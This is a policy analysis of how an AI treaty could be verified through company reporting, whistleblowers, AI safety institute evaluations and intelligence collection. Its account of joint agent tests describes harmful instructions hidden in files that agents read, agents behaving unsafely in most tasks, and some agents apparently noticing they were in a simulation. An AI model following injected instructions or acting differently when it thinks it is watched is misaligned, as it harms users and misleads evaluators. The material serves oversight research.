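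Even if reporting is called a duty, a company that files nothing generally takes little legal risk unless a law requires the report. Filing a false report is riskier because lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October that no federal law or regulation specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that might help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had stalled in Congress.

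Clayton seemed to accept that more was needed. On 17 October he used the visa forms to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The Force has 120 days from its creation, until 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. It has no regulatory powers, so someone else would have to turn them into binding rules.

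Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that independent auditors could examine AI companies and report to their boards, while officials kept the power to verify the results and take enforcement action. Kupor said in an interview reported by MeriTalk that the government would not simply rely on the companies' assurances. For a treaty, an audit that goes only to the board would be of limited use. The auditor would need a duty to tell the regulator about undeclared chips or training.

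The US administration can put heavy pressure on a company without any reporting law. In June, citing security concerns, it forced Anthropic to disable a new model. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* (Sy and Hudgins) calls this step unprecedented. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) argues that Washington's use of export controls to decide which models companies may release amounts to a licensing system. A company that depends on the government's goodwill will probably answer its questions. But officials have to know what to ask, and other countries could not tell whether the officials had asked.

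### China's agencies

China's government has broader authority over its companies. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that companies offering generative AI to the public may have to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities before launch. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. Since November 2025, separate rules have required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours.

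China's binding AI rules apply to companies that provide a service to the public, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names risks such as models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance. California's quarterly summaries may go further on unreleased models than China's binding rules do.

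China also has no single office that could act as its national authority for AI. Lee and Hedlin list four bodies that share oversight of AI companies: the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the industry and science ministries. Many of the top technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models or internal records. Officials from two of the agencies have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, so the government must be getting some information informally.

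Information about an AI incident in China might not leave the country. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, discusses what would happen after a major AI security incident. The episode's summary suggests that Beijing would withhold information instead of sharing it, based on how China handled Covid-19. China's Data Security Law already forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty would have to override that secrecy, or at least give one Chinese agency the standing authority to approve transfers to the international body.

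### What insiders could add

Reporting laws help most when companies are honest or afraid of being caught. A company could still report a legal training run while carrying out an illegal one, for example by secretly switching to 8-bit arithmetic, though the engineers who set the number format would know.

According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure from employees who are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Contracts can keep such employees quiet. Until OpenAI dropped the terms in 2024, for example, its former staff could have lost valuable shares for criticising the company.

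Like the draft treaty, the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would void such terms where they stop people from reporting violations. It would protect anyone who gave credible information in good faith to the coalition or to any member government, including employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials. It would also protect family members and close associates put at risk by a report. Countries would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and other retaliation. They would also have to run confidential reporting channels that connect to the CTB's own.

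California's SB 53 already bans contracts and policies that stop covered employees from disclosing serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who merely knew about a hidden computing cluster might not qualify. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people within the company who have the power to act.

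New York dropped whistleblower protections and independent audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or to a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers.

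EU protection is wider. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers current and former employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants, and nobody can sign away their rights under it. However, it does not override national rules on classified information, which would probably cover a secret government project.

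The ban on gagging clauses and the protection against dismissal would be fairly easy for American and European governments to accept. The new and difficult part of the draft is the list of people who may receive the information.

### Interviews with researchers

Many people who know about a violation will never come forward on their own, so the draft agreement would also let the United States and China interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. The two countries could also track where these researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

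Interviewing the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies once a year looks manageable. At two hours per interview, this would take 10,000 hours, which twenty interviewers working in pairs could cover at 1,000 hours each. Interviewing all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences would take 280 interviewers, still a small organisation by the standards of an intelligence service.

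Employment records could reveal a secret project even if nobody talked. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If 40 experts in distributed training left their jobs within a few months and gave no new employer, an international body could ask their government where they had gone. Scher and colleagues also point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Researchers whose careers the treaty ended would need similar support, or a secret project could hire them cheaply.

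The draft would let the researcher's home government oversee the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. This is a serious weakness, because few people would reveal a state secret with an official from that state in the room. UN inspectors had this problem in Iraq. Their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the inspectors had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and that those people would talk only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present.

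A supervised interview could still catch someone in a contradiction, especially if the interviewer already had chip or employment records to ask about. Private interviews would provide far better evidence, and a treaty could make them the default for every researcher, so that agreeing to one would not look disloyal.

### Would a state protect someone who reported it?

One objection to the draft's whistleblower clauses is that a government violating the treaty will not protect a citizen who exposes it to a rival, and will instead call that person a spy.

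Existing law supports the objection. None of the American protections described above covers disclosure to a foreign government. An American who gave a company's trade secrets to the Chinese government could face up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage, even if the secrets showed that the company was breaking a treaty. China's counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, which could easily include the location of a hidden data centre.

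Scher and colleagues note that neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection system built on it protects informants from their own governments. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details of the country's weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the treaty, but joining would not have helped him much.

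Under the draft, mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement, and the consequences could include sanctions and the loss of AI hardware. But the Executive Council would have to find that a violation had occurred, so the United States and China could each veto a finding about its own conduct.

Two clauses in the text also conflict. One would require the CTB to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The other would require it to give the US and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. Under that clause, the Chinese government would receive a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese project. Removing the engineer's name might not be enough, because only a few dozen people might know the details in the report. The agreement would need an explicit exception for tips about either government.

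The objection is much weaker when a company is cheating and its government is not. That government would want to know about the hidden chips, since it would have to answer for them under the treaty, and it would have little reason to punish the person who found them. In most of these cases, the engineer could avoid contacting a foreign power by reporting to a national regulator, which would pass the evidence on. Existing American and European laws need only modest changes to support this, such as covering more employees and explicitly allowing them to report treaty violations.

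When a government is itself violating the treaty, people who report it need protection from another country. This kind of protection has better precedents, because governments have often sheltered people who brought them a rival's secrets. A 1949 American law allows up to 100 people a year, with their immediate families, to settle in the United States if they are important to national security or intelligence. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The draft agreement would require every member to offer similar refuge, along with travel documents and help with secure transit.

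Asylum only helps people who can get out, though, and a government running a secret project could take away its researchers' passports. Leaving can also be dangerous for those who later go home. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995, and Iraq soon gave UN inspectors a large store of documents it had been hiding. Kamel went back the next year after being promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

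Money might persuade more people to take the risk of reporting violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud, including people who live abroad, between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their treaty text because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their countries. That is probably wise for a treaty that both the United States and China would have to sign. Either country could offer rewards on its own, and would have a strong incentive to do so if it suspected the other of hiding a training run.

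## What AI safety institutes can share across borders

A government can learn that a model exists from a company's report or an engineer's tip, but somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do. Governments mostly leave that testing to AI safety institutes. Britain set up the first one in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

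Under the draft treaty, the ISIA's power to pause a training run would depend on this kind of testing. Somebody would have to choose the tests and decide whether a score was bad enough to justify a pause.

### What an institute knows

An institute that has tested a model knows the method it used, the results, and any weaknesses it found, such as a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. Sometimes it also has access to a model before release. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts this material by how much harm a leak would do and how much it would upset the developer.

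| Information | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|
| Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | Share with other institutes by default |
| Detailed test methods, unfinished research, risk forecasts, results for models already released | Decide case by case |
| Results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of break-ins at AI companies, model weights | Withhold from the group, but perhaps share with a close ally |

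A test method can be dangerous in itself. To measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers may write detailed questions with correct answers, and they learn which prompts get the model to give those answers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Canada's AI safety institute recommends publishing only a description of such a question set, perhaps with invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see the rest. The institute would also let testers send methods for defeating safeguards to the developer or to government bodies such as its foreign counterparts. Thurnherr is more cautious about sharing detailed methods, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

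Institutes have another reason to keep some test questions private. Published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Under a treaty, a government that hosted a test on its own computers could record the questions, so each private set might be usable only once.

The easiest information to share is the least useful for checking compliance. A treaty partner would most want to know about a rival's unreleased models, listed in the bottom row of the table.

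### The network since 2024

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor AI harms and safety incidents.

The network started work in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement was narrower than the Seoul promise and did not include incidents among its four areas. Those areas were research, testing, interpreting results and helping countries with less expertise, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

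In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what the members agreed on, including that others should be able to repeat a test, but they had not agreed on what information testers should share.

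The network completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It advises outside testers on running existing tests that software scores automatically. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. This scope is a sensible start for testers who advise businesses, but a treaty body would need most of what the guide omits. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

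### The joint tests

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the network's first joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They used public question sets that were already too easy to distinguish the best models, because they wanted to compare methods.

| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
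|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics questions, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much room it gave the model to reason. After the teams fixed these two problems, the gap almost disappeared.

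The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately instructed the model in different ways. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions to raise its score, while the other two teams gave it only basic instructions. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. It tested models in ten languages and compared human grades of their answers with grades from AI models. In Kiswahili, the tested models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

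The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, identified only as A and B, each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and others hid a harmful instruction in a file that the agent had to read.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) found that Model A behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14% to 35%. The best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as an agent.

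The AI graders disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language, and were usually more lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, humans marked this as a failure, but some AI graders passed it because the agent had not finished. A few agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently elsewhere.

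Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. The EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same tests and then varied the settings one at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce per task made almost no difference, but making one model's output more random lowered its score. The United States did not take part in this exercise, but the testers used code that its centre had published, so countries can evidently share methods without joining the same tests.

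*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in all three exercises and found no later published exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three, although it is unclear whether Canada wanted to. If a treaty divided the work in the same way, several members would have to accept scores they could not reproduce.

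### Test scores as treaty evidence

Suppose a treaty required a pause whenever a model scored 80 or more on a test of some dangerous skill, and three institutes got the same spread of scores as in the reading test. The American result of 82.7 would require a pause, but the British and Singaporean results would not, even though all three institutes had done honest work.

The American score should count in that case, because what would matter for the treaty is how capable the model is when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. The network's guide similarly warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. It recommends always using the same scoring rules for every model, but allowing different prompts when the aim is to find the upper limit of a model's abilities.

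A high score is much better evidence of a model's abilities than a low one, as long as the model hasn't seen the answers in training. A government that wanted a low score could get one by testing lazily, without falsifying anything. The treaty could guard against this by letting the government that doubts the score write the prompts.

Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. In one set of 79 hacking tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model can do something dangerous one time in five, a test with a single attempt will miss it 80% of the time, and a test with ten attempts will miss it about 11% of the time. Results are also less precise when there are few tasks. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

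Test results are still useful. Singapore's error was found within weeks because the three teams could read one another's code and transcripts. The teams also discussed registering their methods before the next test, which would make it harder to adjust a method after seeing the score. But American and Chinese inspectors testing a secret model for knowledge of weapons would hesitate to exchange such transcripts. They would probably have to work together at the developer's site, as the draft agreement proposes for approving training runs.

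### What a memorandum promises

Some governments have also made bilateral arrangements. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding in May 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information about new AI capabilities and risks, exchange good testing practices, do joint research and support the network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says they may also exchange staff.

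Neither announcement mentions a deadline, access to unreleased models, or a duty to share any particular result. Neither specifies whether the memorandum is legally binding, but governments generally choose this form when they don't want to be bound. Australia was still setting up its institute, so most of the expertise would at first come from Britain.

Australia's earlier agreement with Canada shows how little such a document can require. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The two sides would name contact points within 30 days and agree on a work plan within 180. Neither side has to spend money, neither can take a dispute to court, and either can leave with six months' notice.

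If the Canadian institute discovers that an unreleased model can plan a serious cyberattack, it may tell Australia but doesn't have to. If Canada classifies the finding, the memorandum does not authorise sharing it. If the developer gave access under a confidentiality contract, the institute would probably also need the developer's permission.

Australia would be expected to keep anything it received confidential. But if it wanted to disclose the information to someone else, its only commitment under the text is that it "will seek to provide reasonable notice" to Canada. It wouldn't need Canada's consent. A company that read this clause might reasonably tell the Canadian institute not to share its secrets abroad.

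A memorandum can still lead to real cooperation. Britain and the United States signed one in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes the two governments' plans to run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. Later that year they went further and tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. This is the closest precedent for two governments examining an unreleased model together, but they were close allies and OpenAI had agreed to the tests.

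### Companies can refuse

Eight developers promised at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the British institute check their models before launch. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported a year later that the institute had struggled to get access.

The American centre has done better in some respects. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

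A foreign government that wants those results needs permission from both the company and the institute. The institute has a good reason to refuse, because a company may stop cooperating if its secrets are sent abroad. Thurnherr points out that this would be especially damaging for an institute that can't compel disclosure and may not know what to ask for. A treaty would remove much of the problem if national laws required developers to provide access and allowed institutes to send specified results to the international body. Companies would then have no reason to punish an institute for sharing, since the institute would have no choice.

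### The American centre's troubles

CAISSI, the American centre, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would put the British budget at around $80 million. Britain also announced £100 million for its institute, but this was initial funding, and the government did not describe it as an annual budget. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the American centre needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The best available figure for its current funding is $10 million, which is very little for testing the products of the world's richest AI companies. Canada, with a much smaller AI industry, is spending $50 million to expand its institute, according to Innovation, Science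 and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose a former researcher from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, but dropped him within days, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was the temporary head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

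In June the White House restricted the centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* expected the centre to keep testing models internally, but questioned whether it could still tell the public what it found. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped, and in November it was still not publishing research. A June executive order had given classified testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. The most sensitive American findings may therefore never reach the office that deals with foreign institutes.

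Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or soften findings to please the industry, although the Associated Press describes no case of this happening.

Supporters of the arrangement think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point. The administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model in June, so it can probably persuade a company to hand one over for testing, while a small office in the Commerce Department might struggle to. Test results are also more likely to affect policy if they reach the president's advisers.

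The halt in publication is a bigger problem for foreign governments than the reporting line. Britain's institute also sits inside a government department. Outsiders can trust such a body when they can check its work, as Singapore and Britain did with the American results in 2024. A foreign government could probably accept a tester that answered to the White House if it could still see the code and the logs. Congress could help by giving the centre a basis in law. One bill would do this and slightly increase its budget, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

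### China's institutes

China, one of the two governments that the draft agreement depends on most, is not a member of the network. Its nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. They include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association mainly represents Chinese experts internationally, and its members do the technical work. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, has published tests of leading models for dangerous abilities.

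This makes it hard for a foreign institute to know whom to contact. The association has no regulatory power, and the agencies that do are not part of it. A Chinese laboratory could therefore agree on a test method with its British counterpart but be unable to get an unreleased model from a Chinese developer, or permission to send the results abroad.

Politics also makes sharing harder. The letter from Senator Budd's office praises the American centre for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones, as part of an effort to keep the United States ahead. The tests may be sound, but Chinese officials would have good reason to see the centre as a promoter of American AI.

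Some sharing could begin without membership in the network. The network's guide is public, so Chinese testers can already use it. American and Chinese institutes could also repeat the 2024 exercise with one downloadable model from each country, which would not require company secrets or access to unreleased systems. The first exercise took about two months of weekly meetings. A second would show whether the two sides could get the same score from the same model, and how they would handle different results.

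## What security services would collect and pass on

AI safety institutes can test only the models that somebody gives them. Other countries would depend mainly on their security services to find a data centre or training run that a government has hidden. Both MIRI drafts treat these services' findings as a key source of information for the international body.

### What a service could detect

A large data centre's electricity supply is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues put the power use of one H100 at 700 watts, similar to that of an average American home. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would therefore need 70 megawatts for the chips alone, excluding the rest of the servers and the cooling. A site like that needs a substation and large transmission lines, which are visible even in publicly available satellite pictures. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long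 time and would also be visible by satellite. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which thermal cameras can detect.

A government could disguise a data centre as a factory that uses a lot of electricity. Scher's team suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre. This is more practical than it sounds, because smelters are few and easy to find.

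Chip shipments leave records, including orders, payments, customs forms and messages between dealers. Security services could follow these through interception and informers, including on the black market, where the manufacturer's sales records don't help. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The two figures differ by 900,000 chips, enough for 450 hidden clusters of 2,000 chips each, which shows how much a search can miss.

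Intercepted communications could reveal what people intend to do with the chips. An engineer might complain in a message that a training run has crashed, or a manager might order network equipment for a building registered as a furniture warehouse. The volume of traffic is informative even when the messages are encrypted. A data centre that runs a chatbot exchanges data with its users all day. One that trains a model can be busy for weeks with little outside traffic, although the same is true of a weather-forecasting centre.

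The table shows how useful Scher and colleagues think five methods would be for checking another country's chip clusters.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | Little | Little |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | Very | Little | Little | Little |
| Supply chain tracking | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
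| Black market monitoring | Little | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Informers and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Remote sensing works well for the sites that are hardest to hide. To find smaller ones, a service would have to track purchases and talk to people, which takes longer. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start looking before the agreement takes effect.

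### What it would probably miss

The chips in a hidden cluster of 2,000 H100s would draw only 1.4 megawatts. Servers and cooling might double that, but an ordinary factory can use as much, so the site would need no new transmission line. A large country has far too many factories like that to inspect. The cluster could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in about six days with the fast 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, or in about 15 days with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed.

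Small research teams would be harder still to find. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project with many researchers and AI chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers, since such a team might never make an unusual purchase. They also doubt that services could see much of what a rival does inside its military sites.

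Even when a service has found a data centre, it may not know what the chips are computing. Large training runs do leave a hint, because thousands of chips work and pause together. Meta reported in 2024 that this could make a data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts. But an operator could smooth the load with batteries, or give idle chips meaningless calculations. Scher's team accepts that measurements from outside the fence provide only clues about what a data centre is doing.

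Arguments about a facility's purpose can last for years, as a Cold War dispute shows. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972) allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. American officials had pictures of the building throughout those six years but could not settle the question of its purpose with them. A dispute that long over a data centre would continue well after the training run had ended.

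### The promise not to interfere

Under the draft agreement, each country "undertakes not to interfere" with other countries' national technical means, as long as these operate lawfully. Each country also promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty contains the same two promises.

Both come almost word for word from Article XII of the ABM Treaty. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit that treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting such collection and banning interference with it. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the treaty entered into force in October 1972 and the United States left it in June 2002.

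The MIRI drafts leave out a sentence of Article XII which said that the ban on concealment did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always worked under a roof, for example, could continue to do so. Data centres are also roofed, and their owners routinely encrypt network traffic. The drafts ban only deliberate concealment, so they probably allow these practices, but a suspicious government could claim that a rival had introduced stronger encryption to hide a training run.

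The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument in the 1970s about encrypted radio signals from missile tests. The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with it by requiring each side to share almost all of that data. An AI treaty should restore the exemption for normal business practices and specify which measurements a data centre must leave readable.

Both drafts count hacking among national technical means, which creates a problem the ABM Treaty's negotiators did not face. A satellite passes overhead without touching anything, but a hacker has to break into a company's network and could steal or damage what is there. If an American company discovered a Chinese intrusion and closed the security hole, China might call that interference. The United States would reply that the intrusion was illegal and that the treaty did not protect it. Negotiators could avoid this dispute by listing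 the protected methods and leaving out hacking. Both countries would probably keep hacking anyway, but neither could accuse the other of violating the treaty by fixing its software.

The ABM Treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two sides could discuss unintended interference, among other things. The draft agreement has a general procedure for disputes but no such forum. One would be useful for raising technical problems, such as a new cooling system that makes a data centre's heat harder to measure from space, without making an accusation.

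### Two national efforts instead of one agency

The international body would have no spies or satellites of its own under either draft. Its Information Consolidation division would compare countries' declarations with the intelligence that countries chose to send. The draft agreement, unlike the draft treaty, would also have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, built on their existing intelligence services. The CTB would set standards for this work and coordinate it.

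Scher and colleagues favor this design partly because they know of no precedent for giving an international body an intelligence service strong enough to reassure governments by itself. They also consider such a service unnecessary, because any government that understood the danger of superintelligence would already want to watch its rivals. The United States and China would insist on their own analysis, and two separate efforts would be less likely to miss the same site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors already receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies.

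These reasons are mostly convincing. A new service would need years to build satellites and recruit informers, and few governments would welcome foreign spies who worked for an international organisation. But the draft agreement is vague about whether countries must share what their services find. Each country would use its technical means to check compliance, and the CTB would be ready to receive the results. A country that must report an illegal training run must also halt it, so the duty to report seems to cover only runs on the country's own territory.

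The CTB would have to give Washington and Beijing everything it received, but the two governments would be free to share only what suited them.

A disputed accusation would put other countries in a difficult position. If the United States told Kenya that China was hiding a data centre, and China denied it, Kenya would have little means of checking and could lose trade or investment by siding with either.

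Weaker countries have raised similar concerns before. During the negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, some governments argued that national technical means should not be an authorised way to verify compliance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. The final text does recognise these means, but it also provides for an International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors whose data all members can use.

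The rivalry between the United States and China would give other countries some protection, because each would be glad to expose the other's cheating. The greater danger is that a government would report some violations and keep quiet about others, for example if the United States discovered a secret project in an allied country and did not disclose it.

The CTB could reduce this dependence by buying commercial satellite pictures and sharing its analysis with every member. Kenya could then see for itself whether a suspected site had a new substation. That would help with data centres of 10,000 chips or more, but Kenya would still have to rely on others for information about a cluster of 2,000.

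### How a service releases a secret

Suppose the US intelligence services suspect that a warehouse in a member country contains 2,000 undeclared H100s. They have a satellite picture of new cooling equipment and an intercepted call about network cables. Britain has given them a report from an agent who works for the company that installed the cooling. American officials would go through roughly four steps to warn the CTB.

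Before passing on a report, security services would assess its sources. Many Western services grade the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6, so a report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Officials would also consider what they could lose by sharing it. If an intercepted phone line were their only way to listen to an important ministry, they might decide that a warning about one warehouse was not worth the risk.

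Next they would remove details that could identify the sources. "The purchasing manager told a supplier on Tuesday that hall 3 needs more cable" might become "this warehouse probably contains between 1,500 and 2,500 AI chips". American agencies often put the edited version below a "tear line" in the original report so that they can pass it on separately. They may also blur pictures. After President Trump posted a very sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site in August 2019, amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which American spy satellite had taken it.

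Removing detail from a report protects the source but gives readers much less reason to believe it. The CTB's analysts would see an estimate of 2,000 chips without knowing whether it came from a photograph, a witness or a guess.

The officials would then mark the cleaned version to show who may receive it. The American marking NOFORN bars release to any foreign national, while "REL TO" lists the countries or organisations that may receive the information. The CTB would need its own marking because its staff would come from many countries. Without one, officials would have to decide each case separately, and an individual official is usually safest not releasing the information.

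Finally, they would need Britain's consent to use the agent's report. This requirement is called originator control, or the third-party rule, and Scher and colleagues note that it can apply even to bodies that oversee intelligence services. If Britain refused, the United States could send only the picture of the new cooling equipment and the intercept about the cable order, which might not be enough to persuade anyone to approve an inspection.

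Governments take this rule seriously. In 2010 a British court ordered publication of a short summary of what American services had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. British ministers had argued that publication might lead the United States to share less in future. In 2013 Parliament stopped courts from ordering this kind of disclosure of sensitive intelligence.

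The steps also take time. If the Americans spent three days on the assessment and the rewriting, and the British took a week to answer, the warning would reach the CTB on the tenth day. By then, a cluster of 2,000 H100s that had started an 8-bit run on the first day would have passed the prohibited threshold. Allied services could save time by agreeing in advance that certain facts, such as a suspected site's location and approximate number of chips, may always go to the CTB.

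### Why allies share more than rivals

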